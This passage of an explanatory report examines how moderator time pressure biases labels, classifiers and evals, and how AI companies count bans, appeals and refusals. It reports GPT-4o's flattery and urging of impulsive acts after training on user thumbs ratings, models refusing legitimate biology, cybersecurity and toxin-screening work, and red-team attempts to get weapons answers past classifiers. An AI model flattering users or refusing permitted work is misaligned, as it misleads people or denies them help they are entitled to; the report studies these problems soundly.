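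A platform could test how counting reversals in reviewers' ratings changes their decisions by telling a random half of them that reversals will count, then planting the same posts, with known correct decisions, in everyone's queue. If the reviewers who were told made fewer wrongful removals without missing more violations, they would have learned from the appeals. If they removed fewer posts of every kind, including violations, they would be protecting their ratings. The platform could then repeat the test with appeals open to people who report posts, which should make reviewers less inclined to protect their ratings by leaving violations up, if they expect reporters to appeal.

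## What happens when these decisions train and test AI safety classifiers

If reviewers leave violations up to protect their ratings, those mistakes may also affect the platform's next safety classifier. A platform that keeps the decisions as labels will use them to train the classifier, and perhaps to test it.

### One workforce for enforcement and labelling

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook planned the work of its human reviewers, whose time it had to divide between enforcing its rules and labelling content to train models. Its record of each past review included the label, the time the reviewer spent and whether a user or a classifier had flagged the post. Facebook could also have reviewers check a sample of the content its classifiers had flagged. The same people could therefore make enforcement decisions and supply the labels used to train and test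 classifiers.

The paper doesn't give the share of training labels that came from ordinary enforcement. But *TAR on Social Media* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) treats gathering training data as a normal purpose of systems in which software chooses posts for people to review.

Facebook used a simulator, QUEST, to test changes before making them. In one example, moving a queue to reviewers in Texas would have raised their workload from 96.4% to 99.6% of their available time, and the average time to a decision from 189 to 1,343 seconds. With so little slack, a manager would find faster reviews very attractive. But when Facebook simulated a rise in cases, it kept review times roughly the same. The simulator could show how long posts would wait, but not whether busier reviewers would review them less carefully and produce worse labels.

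### Meta and TikTok hand more review to AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. The AI systems are built on large language models, and the vendors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta aims to hand over 90% of moderation for specific content formats to AI by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection. In August 2025, it had announced that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London, according to Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026).

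Some layoffs had causes other than AI. Telus, another contractor, laid off 2,062 people in Barcelona in 2025 after Meta ended its contract. The companies' lawyers cited economic reasons, while a union called the layoffs retaliation for workers' legal claims, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

People still decide what counts as a right answer. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. Experienced reviewers should give better answers than those working the ordinary queue. Meta doesn't say how long the experienced reviewers get for each post, or whether they see the AI's decision first.

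Some early results are hard to explain as AI systems copying reviewers' decisions. Meta reports that one system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and that another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A large language model can apply a written rule without training on moderators' decisions, so hurried reviewers may affect it less than they affected older classifiers. But someone still had to judge which decisions were mistakes, so labels remain important for testing even when a model needs fewer of them for training.

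There may also be fewer people to notice errors. According to the staff account relayed by Harrison Dupré, some of Meta's moderation teams have shrunk to two thirds or half of their former size. In March, Meta promised that people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users who had lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI.

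### What missed violations do to a classifier

A classifier learns to predict labels, which may differ from the truth. Consider all the posts that look alike to it, and let p be the share of them that are really harmful. Reviewers miss a share a of harmful posts and wrongly flag a share b of harmless ones. A post gets the label "harmful" if it is harmful and the reviewer catches it, or if it is harmless and the reviewer flags it by mistake. With enough data, the classifier will therefore learn

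learned probability = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

Suppose hurried reviewers miss 30% of harmful posts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. If a post has probability p of being harmful, a classifier trained on their decisions learns to score it 0.68p + 0.02. A platform that removes posts scoring above 0.5 then removes only those with p above 0.48 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.71. The reviewers' errors make the classifier as lenient as raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.71 would.

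If the two error rates are swapped, the learned probability is 0.68p + 0.30, and a score of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability of 0.29. The platform then removes many posts that are probably harmless.

| Harmful posts missed (a) | Harmless posts flagged (b) | What a cut-off of 0.5 means on the true scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 0.55 |
| 30% | 2% | 0.71 |
| 2% | 10% | 0.45 |
| 2% | 30% | 0.29 |

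A classifier trained on reviewers' decisions errs in the same direction as the reviewers. If their screen makes removing a post slower than leaving it up, time pressure will probably raise the share of violating posts they leave up more than the share of acceptable posts they remove, and the next classifier will be too lenient.

A platform that knew both rates could undo the effect by choosing a different cut-off. In the 30% and 2% case, a learned probability of 0.36 corresponds to a true probability of 0.5. Makhijani and colleagues mention that Facebook had a system, CLARA, that estimated reviewers' error rates from their decisions. But estimates based on reviewers' own decisions tend to miss mistakes that all the reviewers make.

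### A perfect classifier can fail the test

Now suppose the same reviewers label an eval, a set of items used to score a classifier. It contains 1,000 posts, and 100 of them are harmful.

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 70 | 30 |
| Really harmless | 18 | 882 |

A perfect classifier flags exactly the 100 harmful posts. Reviewers labeled only 70 of those as harmful, so its measured precision is 70%. They labeled 88 posts as harmful in total, so its measured recall is about 80% (70 of 88). A classifier that reproduced every reviewer's decision would score 100% on both measures, although its true precision is about 80% and its true recall is 70%. A platform that required 90% measured precision before letting AI enforce a rule would reject the perfect classifier and deploy the one that reproduces the reviewers' errors.

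The labels also distort comparisons between imperfect classifiers. Flagging a harmful post matches the label 70% of the time and leaving it up matches 30% of the time, so flagging one more harmful post raises the expected number of correct answers by 0.4. Flagging one more harmless post lowers it by 0.96 (0.98 − 0.02). The eval therefore favours lenient classifiers, because a classifier has to catch 2.4 extra violations to offset one false positive, when on correct labels it would need only one.

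Wrong labels matter more as classifiers improve. In the example, 48 of the 1,000 labels are wrong. A classifier that judges 98% of posts correctly, whether their labels are right or wrong, will disagree with about 66 labels. In 47 of those cases (71%), the label is wrong.

Image recognition has the same problem. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that in difficult image tests, 31% to 48% of the apparent errors by the five most accurate models were on images whose labels checkers judged wrong. The problem is probably smaller in ordinary tests, because choosing items that models get wrong also picks out mislabelled ones. A safety team that builds a hard eval from its classifier's past errors is likely to include many of its labellers' mistakes.

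Labels can also change while the posts stay the same, as with nudity on Instagram. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an earlier rise in the measured prevalence of violent content on Facebook to better training for labellers. The same classifier could get different scores when tested on labels from before and after such a change.

AI is also starting to label these samples. In March 2026, Meta said it was using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. In the next enforcement report, covering the first half of 2026, Meta estimated that adult nudity made up 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook, down from 0.10–0.11%. Meta attributed the decline to large language models that had closed gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but a change in how Meta measured prevalence could also have contributed. If similar models enforce the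 rules and label the samples, the estimate will leave out any violation that both miss.

### Why errors in hard cases do more damage

A classifier can copy reviewers' mistakes only if the mistakes follow a pattern. It can't learn to copy a tired reviewer's occasional wrong keypress, because nothing about the post predicts the error.

Suppose 70 of the 100 harmful posts are obvious insults and 30 use coded language, and the classifier can recognise both kinds. Reviewers miss 30 of the 100, but these misses can be split between the two kinds in different ways. The table is for a classifier that has learned from many posts in these proportions and uses a cut-off of 0.5.

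| Where reviewers' 30 misses fall | Score for obvious insults | Score for coded insults | Harmful posts the classifier misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly: 21 obvious, 9 coded | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Mostly on coded insults: 12 obvious, 18 coded | 0.83 | 0.40 | 30 |
| Only on coded insults: 0 obvious, 30 coded | 1.00 | 0.00 | 30 |

When the misses are random, the classifier does better than the reviewers whose labels trained it. But when most of the misses fall on coded insults, it misses all 30, even where reviewers caught 40% of them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.36 would solve the problem in the second row but not in the third, where the labels contain no sign that coded insults are harmful.

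Random labeling errors mean the classifier needs more examples to learn the same thing, and they lower even a perfect classifier's score on the eval. More data reduces the training problem, but more labels from the same reviewers won't correct a mistake they make consistently.

Hurried reviewers are likely to make the second kind of mistake, because skipping a step affects only the posts for which that step matters. *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022) had annotators label 6,846 online comments with and without the comment each was replying to, and some labels changed when annotators saw that earlier comment. If moderators don't have time to open the thread, their errors will mainly be on comments like these. A classifier trained on their decisions could then learn to ignore the conversation even when given all of it, because the moderators hadn't read it.

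### Posts that never get a label

All of these calculations assume that someone has reviewed every post, but most posts never reach a human reviewer, so they have no human label.

In a hypothetical service with 100,000 posts, 1,000 are harmful. Users and software send 2,000 posts for review, including 600 harmful ones, and reviewers catch 540 of those. Recall is 90% on the reviewed posts but only 54% across the whole service, because nobody reviewed the other 400 harmful posts. If engineers treat unreviewed posts as harmless when they train the next classifier, those 400 posts and the 60 that reviewers missed will all be mislabeled, which is 46% of the harmful posts.

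Appeals correct some labels, mostly those of wrongly removed posts. In the earlier example of 10,000 moderated posts, appeals corrected 25 of the 100 wrongful removals and none of the 300 missed violations. Retraining on the corrected labels would lower b from 1.1% to about 0.9% and leave a at around 25%. The classifier would become slightly more lenient but no better at finding the violations reviewers miss.

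Letting software choose what people review can reduce the work of finding harmful content. Yang and colleagues simulated this with two fully labelled collections, 115,737 comments from Wikipedia discussions and 61,232 exchanges from the social network ASKfm. In each round, a model picked 100 or 200 items, received their labels and was retrained. Picking the items with the most uncertain or the highest scores worked better than picking at random, and the method reduced the reviewing needed to find 80% of the harmful items by 20% to 55%. One type of attack made up 0.19% of the Wikipedia comments, so a random sample of 8,000 would have contained about 15 examples.

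The simulation looked up each label in the collection and treated it as correct, so it doesn't show what happens when reviewers are careless. If reviewers wrongly clear a certain kind of post, the model will score similar posts lower, and fewer of those will reach a reviewer who might correct the mistake. Yang and colleagues could measure recall exactly because they had labels for the whole collection. They note that a real project would estimate it from a labelled random sample.

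### Experiments on extra steps, pay and speed

The best evidence that labels depend on which decision takes the least effort comes from a randomised experiment on an unrelated subject. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each beside a value that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's output, and marked the value correct or incorrect. Half of the participants also had to enter the right value whenever they chose "incorrect".

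The people with the extra step accepted more wrong values and rejected fewer right ones. If a wrong value is like a violation, the extra step raised a and lowered b, as one would expect from a screen that makes removal slower. Accuracy was 68% with the extra step and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared after the researchers controlled for other factors.

Some hate-speech datasets also require extra work from annotators who label a text as hateful. For *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021), annotators earned $0.16 a tweet. Those who marked a tweet as hateful had to identify both its target and the hateful action, or the researchers would reject their work. *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection* (2022) required two further annotations for each hateful comment. The result from Beck and colleagues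 suggests that such designs lose some hateful labels. But the extra questions collect useful detail and can expose careless work. In the pilot for the tweet dataset, annotators who highlighted the entire text had almost always done a poor job.

Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of their £1.95 pay, if they finished in the most accurate 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was too small or too unlikely, or because people were already doing their best.

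Payment per item can lead workers to label carelessly. *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022) used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and some workers labelled posts at random or used only one or two categories. The researchers blamed the payment system, which rewards speed. They banned these workers and had others redo the work. Average consensus on three categories, "neutral", "abusive" and "hate", rose from 0.65 to 0.80. Part of that rise was inevitable, because the researchers had looked for bad workers partly among those who disagreed with the majority. That method would also have flagged a careful worker who noticed something the others missed, though the researchers checked the work by hand before banning anyone.

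The evidence on speed is mixed. In the emissions experiment, total time was almost uncorrelated with accuracy. After adjusting for other factors, slower people were more accurate and caught more wrong values, but they also rejected more correct ones. They chose their own pace, so these results are weak evidence of what happens when an employer imposes one.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people as they labelled batches of tweets. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under nine seconds by the sixth batch. Most of the speed-up came early, when practice made the annotators faster without lowering their agreement. Agreement fell most sharply later, after the pace had levelled off. Around then, the annotators also began to give the same label to longer runs of tweets, possibly from boredom. Three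 people on one project can't settle whether faster labelling is less reliable, but their results show why a short time per label doesn't prove that the label is bad.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, cites evidence that tight deadlines lead annotators to rely on shortcuts. It adds that this may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. For example, two moderators will agree almost perfectly if they both delete every highlighted word.

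The studies of moderators and patent examiners cover only decisions, while these experiments go only as far as labels. None of them traces the effect of a speed target through the labels to a classifier's behaviour. The formula connects the two, but it needs values for a and b, and none of the studies measured both with and without a target and then trained a classifier on the results.

A platform could do this fairly cheaply by giving the same 20,000 posts to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers, allowing one group 20 seconds per post and the other two minutes, and training the same model on each set of labels. Reviewing would take about 111 hours for the first group and 667 for the second. A separate panel would then have to label the test posts without a time limit, because using either group's labels would favour the model trained by that group.

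### How much agreement is enough

Dataset builders usually report how often annotators agree, but raw agreement can be flattering when most items are harmless. If two people each mark 9% of posts as harmful at random, they will agree on 84% of posts by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

κ is about 0.69 for two people who agree on 95% of posts and each mark 9% as harmful. It would be 1 if they always agreed and 0 if they agreed only as often as chance would produce.

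Kappa doesn't measure correctness either. *Counting on Consensus* points out that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may mean a case is ambiguous. It also cites research that found people in different countries label English hate speech very differently. An eval labelled in one country may therefore have a high kappa and still contain labels that people elsewhere would reject.

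Majority voting can lower accuracy on hard cases. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules. If three people with these catch rates vote independently, the majority will catch 91% of the spelling errors and just 23% of the others. Adding more voters would widen the gap.

### Relabelling without the clock

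The most direct remedy is to have skilled people judge a random sample of labelled posts again, with as much time as they need and without seeing the first decision. Judging 1,000 posts at two minutes each takes 33 hours. If 100 of them turn out to be harmful and the first reviewers missed 30 of those, the estimate of a is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the cut-off should move from 0.5 to between about 0.32 and 0.41.

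Hiding the first decision is important because people tend to accept what they are shown. In the emissions experiment, participants who liked AI and automation let through more of the errors attributed to it, while sceptics were more accurate. The largest group, who hadn't taken the attitude survey, performed much like the enthusiasts. A platform that asks reviewers to confirm an AI's decisions will probably find fewer mistakes than one that asks them to judge the posts from scratch.

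A single average for a and b is not enough if the errors cluster. The sample needs enough posts of each kind, in each language and from each queue, to show where reviewers make mistakes. Relabellers can also misread the rules in the same way the original reviewers did, as at Phoenix, and giving them more time won't correct that.

A random sample of everything on a service needs even more care, because violations there are rare. Suppose 100 posts in 100,000 are harmful, and the labellers have the same error rates of 30% and 2%. They will correctly label 70 harmful posts and wrongly flag about 2,000 harmless ones. Measured against these labels, a perfect classifier would appear to have a recall of about 3%. The platform can correct most of these errors by giving every flagged post a second, slower review, which would take about 69 hours at two minutes per post. That would remove false alarms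 but wouldn't recover the 30 harmful posts the first labellers missed.

### Keeping the time and the disagreement

Facebook's records already linked each label to the time the reviewer had spent. A platform with such data can check whether the fastest labels change its results. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports a check like this from a study in which people compared pieces of writing. One annotator took a median of 108 seconds per pair, while the slowest took 418. The researchers kept the fast annotator's judgments because leaving them out moved the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. They also noted that this annotator was an English major and professional reader.

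The check can identify a careless individual, but it's less useful when everyone works to the same target. Throwing out all fast labels would leave an unusually difficult training set, because obvious cases take less time. It would be better to compare fast and slow labels within one queue and relabel some of each. Recording each label's queue and the target in force that day would let engineers check whether labels changed when the target did.

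Platforms can also keep every annotator's answer instead of only the majority's. Eight people labelled each comment in the Wikipedia collection, and Yang and colleagues counted a comment as an attack if at least five of them did. This treats a comment with a five-to-three vote the same as one with a unanimous vote. A classifier trained on the share of annotators who labelled each comment an attack would learn 0.63 for the first comment and 1 for the second, and the platform could have a person review the first.

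Keeping the votes preserves information about doubt, but it doesn't remove a shared bias. If all eight people are rushed, the average share of votes follows the same formula as before, with the same a and b. Scoring annotators by agreement also makes the votes less informative about doubt, because annotators may give the answer they expect from others instead of their own.

### Separating labelling from enforcement

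Lawyers searching large document collections for evidence sometimes work in two stages, with more expensive staff labelling the training data and cheaper staff handling routine review. Yang and colleagues suggest adapting such methods to content moderation. The labelling team could then have its own pace and quality checks, while the enforcement team kept the deadlines it needs to limit harm. Meta has moved toward this by using its most experienced reviewers as a standard for testing AI.

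A separate labelling team costs more per label, but it can be small if software chooses most of its cases well and a random sample covers the rest. The team also has to keep up with new slang and new rules, which enforcement staff see first. One way is to send it some of each day's enforcement cases without the original decisions. Comparing its labels with those decisions would also show how much the enforcement team's targets were affecting its work.

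Moving the labelling to a separate team isn't enough by itself. Many of the data labellers Equidem interviewed worked under targets much like the moderators', and online annotators often earn a fixed amount per item, which gives them the same reason to hurry. *Counting on Consensus* recommends fair hourly pay based on how long the work actually takes, higher pay for harder items, and no excessive time limits.

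## User ratings and account bans at AI companies

Chatbot users also label answers when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI added these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days. The case concerns a model's answers rather than enforcement decisions, but it shows what can happen when a company trains an AI system on a satisfaction measure.

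### OpenAI adds the thumbs to training

In this stage of training, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce responses like those that scored well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

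A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, training favours flattery when

0.6w > 0.2(1 − w)

or when w is above 0.25. Raising w from zero to 0.15 wouldn't make the model flatter anyone. If a second change pushed just as hard in the same direction, the total would pass 0.25 and training would favour flattery. OpenAI's explanation is similar. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial individually.

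OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account reports training a version without the thumbs signal to see if the flattery disappeared. OpenAI's admission is good evidence that the update made the model more sycophantic, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs signal contributed.

### Users liked it, but some testers were uneasy

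Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for sycophancy and had no release test for it. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call".

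The user trial was a poor check because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs up and down. A model trained to earn more thumbs up should do well in a trial that counts them, even if its answers have become worse. Audits in Phoenix had the same weakness when auditors shared the reviewers' misreading. The expert testers' judgment was more independent, but they had only an impression, and the numbers were favourable.

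OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, rely more on hands-on testing and give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That last change may help with answers that users like at first but later find disappointing. It wouldn't help when users remain happy with bad advice.

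Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general problem as models exploiting the quirks of their human raters instead of giving better answers. Companies can also overcorrect. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported much less sycophancy than in the previous version, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

A safety classifier trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would probably become too lenient, like a moderator rated by the people whose posts they remove. The effect could be stronger than that of a bonus on call-centre agents, because training changes the model itself, while agents can ignore a bonus. OpenAI doesn't report using the ratings to train safety classifiers.

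### Anthropic's 11.4 million bans

AI companies also ban accounts, and Anthropic publishes its totals every six months. The table combines Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) with later editions of the same page, now called *System Trust and Reporting*, from August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The percentages are calculated from Anthropic's rounded figures.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Reversals | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate |
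|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but reversals rose about 25-fold. At the previous overturn rate, the 398,000 appeals would have led to about 13,000 reversals instead of 42,000. The totals don't show whether Anthropic made more mistakes, its appeal team became more generous, or one faulty rule caused thousands of wrongful bans at once.

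The ban figures also don't show how many people misused Claude. The two earlier editions mention only violations of the Usage Policy, while the later ones also cover the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Anthropic doesn't break the bans down by reason, so some of the growth may come from enforcing or counting more kinds of violation. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists creating an account from an unsupported location as a reason for a ban. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints in October from people who had verified their identity with Russian documents. Those bans came too late for the table, but they show that accounts can be banned for reasons other than a harmful request.

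One person or company can also hold many accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Someone running accounts like these has little reason to appeal each ban, so banning a large batch of them would lower the number of appeals per ban even if Anthropic treated ordinary users the same as before.

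The reversals give only a rough idea of how many bans were wrong. If every reversal was correct and one wrongly banned user in ten appealed, 42,000 reversals would imply 420,000 wrongful bans, or 3.7% of all bans. If half appealed, the figure would be 84,000, or 0.7%. Anthropic doesn't publish the appeal rate among wrongly banned users.

### Warnings and mass suspensions at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows government requests and child-safety reports, and links to separate reports with the moderation data that EU law requires. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings to users under "suspension", so the total for that category is higher than the number of suspended accounts. OpenAI also counts each action separately, and one piece of content can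 lead to several.

OpenAI's published response times should also be read with care, because the figure for a broad category is the median of its subcategories' medians, not weighted by the number of reports. If a category had two subcategories, one with 1,000 reports and a median of one hour and the other with two reports and a median of 99 hours, the published figure would be 50 hours.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes selected bans in detail, including one of a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency to deceive young men in Indonesia. Such cases show what OpenAI looks for, but not how often it bans the wrong account.

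Some mistakes also never go through an appeal. OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that an issue had "incorrectly suspended" some accounts, and restored them. The incident on 5 June 2026 lasted less than three hours, according to Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026). A count of successful appeals would leave out accounts restored this way, even though all of them were false positives.

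In the OpenAI forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* (2026), a user called Madbaron complained that people who had appealed quickly and lost stayed banned, while those who had waited got their accounts back. An OpenAI representative replied that Madbaron's account had been banned a day before the mass suspension and that specialists had reviewed it manually, so the case doesn't prove the complaint. But the representative confirmed that support staff can't reopen a case after a final appeal decision, so a mistaken rejection could be hard to correct.

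Appeals and restored accounts also don't measure missed harm. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group CCDH, describes a September 2025 test in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl and used OpenAI's form to report harmful answers about self-harm and eating disorders. Twenty reports from one invented user are too few to estimate a general response rate, and OpenAI may have looked at some without replying.

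### How companies count wrongful refusals

Safety classifiers also block requests or answers during a conversation. Refusing a harmless request is a false positive, which AI companies call over-refusal. Companies have to measure it alongside missed harm, because a classifier could eliminate over-refusal by blocking nothing, or missed harm by blocking everything.

One way to compare classifiers fairly is to hold one kind of error roughly constant. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's defences against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set the thresholds of two systems so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. Testers then tried to get dangerous answers past them. Because the two systems' refusal rates on WildChat matched, a stricter threshold couldn't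 explain why one let less through.

Anthropic's earlier system refused 0.38% of requests in live traffic. The newest version flagged 0.05% in a trial alongside the live system. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the newest version, and none got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

These percentages include correct refusals as well as errors. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous and both systems catch all of them. The earlier system would flag 3,800 requests, 3,700 of them harmless, and the newer one would flag 500, 400 of them harmless. The newer system would wrongly flag far fewer requests, but 80% of its flags would still be errors.

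The researchers kept the cutoff score constant, so an increase in dangerous traffic would produce more flags. A company that reset the cutoff every month to keep flags at 0.05% of traffic would repeat US Bank's mistake of capping alerts.

A classifier that flags a small share of requests can still affect many conversations. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which hands some flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them, which Anthropic calls a fallback. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, according to a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. If a session has 20 requests and each has a 0.25% chance of triggering a fallback, about 5% of sessions will contain at least one.

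The refusal rate was much higher for specialists. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The testing company Vals AI found refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic had reported very low over-refusal at launch, but that result came from prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. The average refusal rate across ordinary users can be low even when a biologist finds the model almost unusable for work.

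### Refusing a safety task

Refusals can also hinder safety work. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked AI models to screen 200 biological sequences, half stand-ins for toxins and half harmless.

| Model | Toxin stand-ins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

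Opus 4.8 distinguished between the two groups better than Sonnet 5 did, but refusing to screen a sequence is not the same as identifying a toxin. The researchers excluded refused sequences from the error rates, which therefore covered only about half of the set for each model. The refused half also contained more toxins, so these rates are hard to compare with those of a model that screened everything.

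*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks against professional attackers in a competition. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal counted as an error. This measures wrongful refusals realistically but can't measure missed harm. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

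The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, and they also counted answers that recommended consulting a professional. The count therefore depends on how a refusal is worded, and the search could miss an answer that politely leaves out the useful part.

### The case for caution and the pressure to relax

A needless refusal denies the user help, and even a short delay can matter to someone defending a network under attack. But a company may be right to accept many needless refusals when the harm it wants to prevent is severe. Under the formula used for Germany's fines, if missing a dangerous request does 99 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one, the company should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a fallback harms the user only a fifth as much as a refusal, the company can use it when that chance is above about 0.2%.

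Users' complaints inform the company about only one side of this trade-off. Developers had criticised Anthropic's frequent interventions, and an entrepreneur told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of them (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). The company loses money soon after a customer leaves, but it may never learn that someone misused an answer.

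Anthropic has since reduced the interventions. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that an update had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. In September, Axios reported that some users would also see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

Neither percentage measures how much protection remained. Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 requests, 90 of them dangerous. After an 85% cut, it flags 150. A better classifier could still catch all 90, but the old one with a looser threshold might catch only 50. Users would notice the same improvement in both cases, but in the second, 40 more dangerous requests would get through.

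Anthropic presented the biology update as a reduction in false positives. It had told Axios in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve, so it may have planned the change before the complaints grew. For cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin in Fable 5.1, released in September, and accepted that its classifiers would still block some harmless requests. It had found no evidence of a critical way around the safeguards. Keeping the wider margin counts against the idea that complaints alone decide the threshold, though they may still influence it.

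A company can also reduce refusals by changing its rules. In July, Anthropic began allowing Claude Opus 5 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps defenders. It continued to block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers do more often. Refusing to search source code for vulnerabilities was correct under the old rule but became an error under the new one, so refusal rates from before and after the change don't measure the same thing.

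Users don't complain about restrictions they don't know exist. Fable 5 originally limited its help with developing advanced AI models without telling users. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, so they caused very few false positives. It apologised for hiding them and warned that making them visible would cause more false positives for a time, because people can probe visible safeguards for weaknesses. Users were likely to complain more after the change, partly because they could now see the restrictions, so a company that judged its safeguards by complaints would have preferred to keep them hidden.

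### No published time targets for reviewers

There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic sets throughput targets or handling-time limits for the teams that review accounts. OpenAI promises in *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) to review reports "as quickly as possible", and Anthropic promises to answer appeals "as soon as we can". OpenAI's EU data include median response times, but these don't show what managers asked of reviewers.

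In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI said that trained staff typically reviewed violations that could lead to an account's termination. Internal experts regularly checked these reviewers' performance and gave more training where they found patterns of mistakes. A person also reviewed appeals. These performance checks resemble the audits at Facebook's contractors, but OpenAI doesn't give a target score or say that reviewers lose pay or jobs for missing one. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers built from Claude models and mentions no targets for human reviewers.

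The targets at social media companies aren't evidence that AI companies use them too. An AI company may have fewer cases for people to review, or its reviewers may need more time for each case because they have to read a long conversation. The published documents don't give the number of cases per reviewer, so outsiders can't estimate the time available for each case the way they could for moderators in India.

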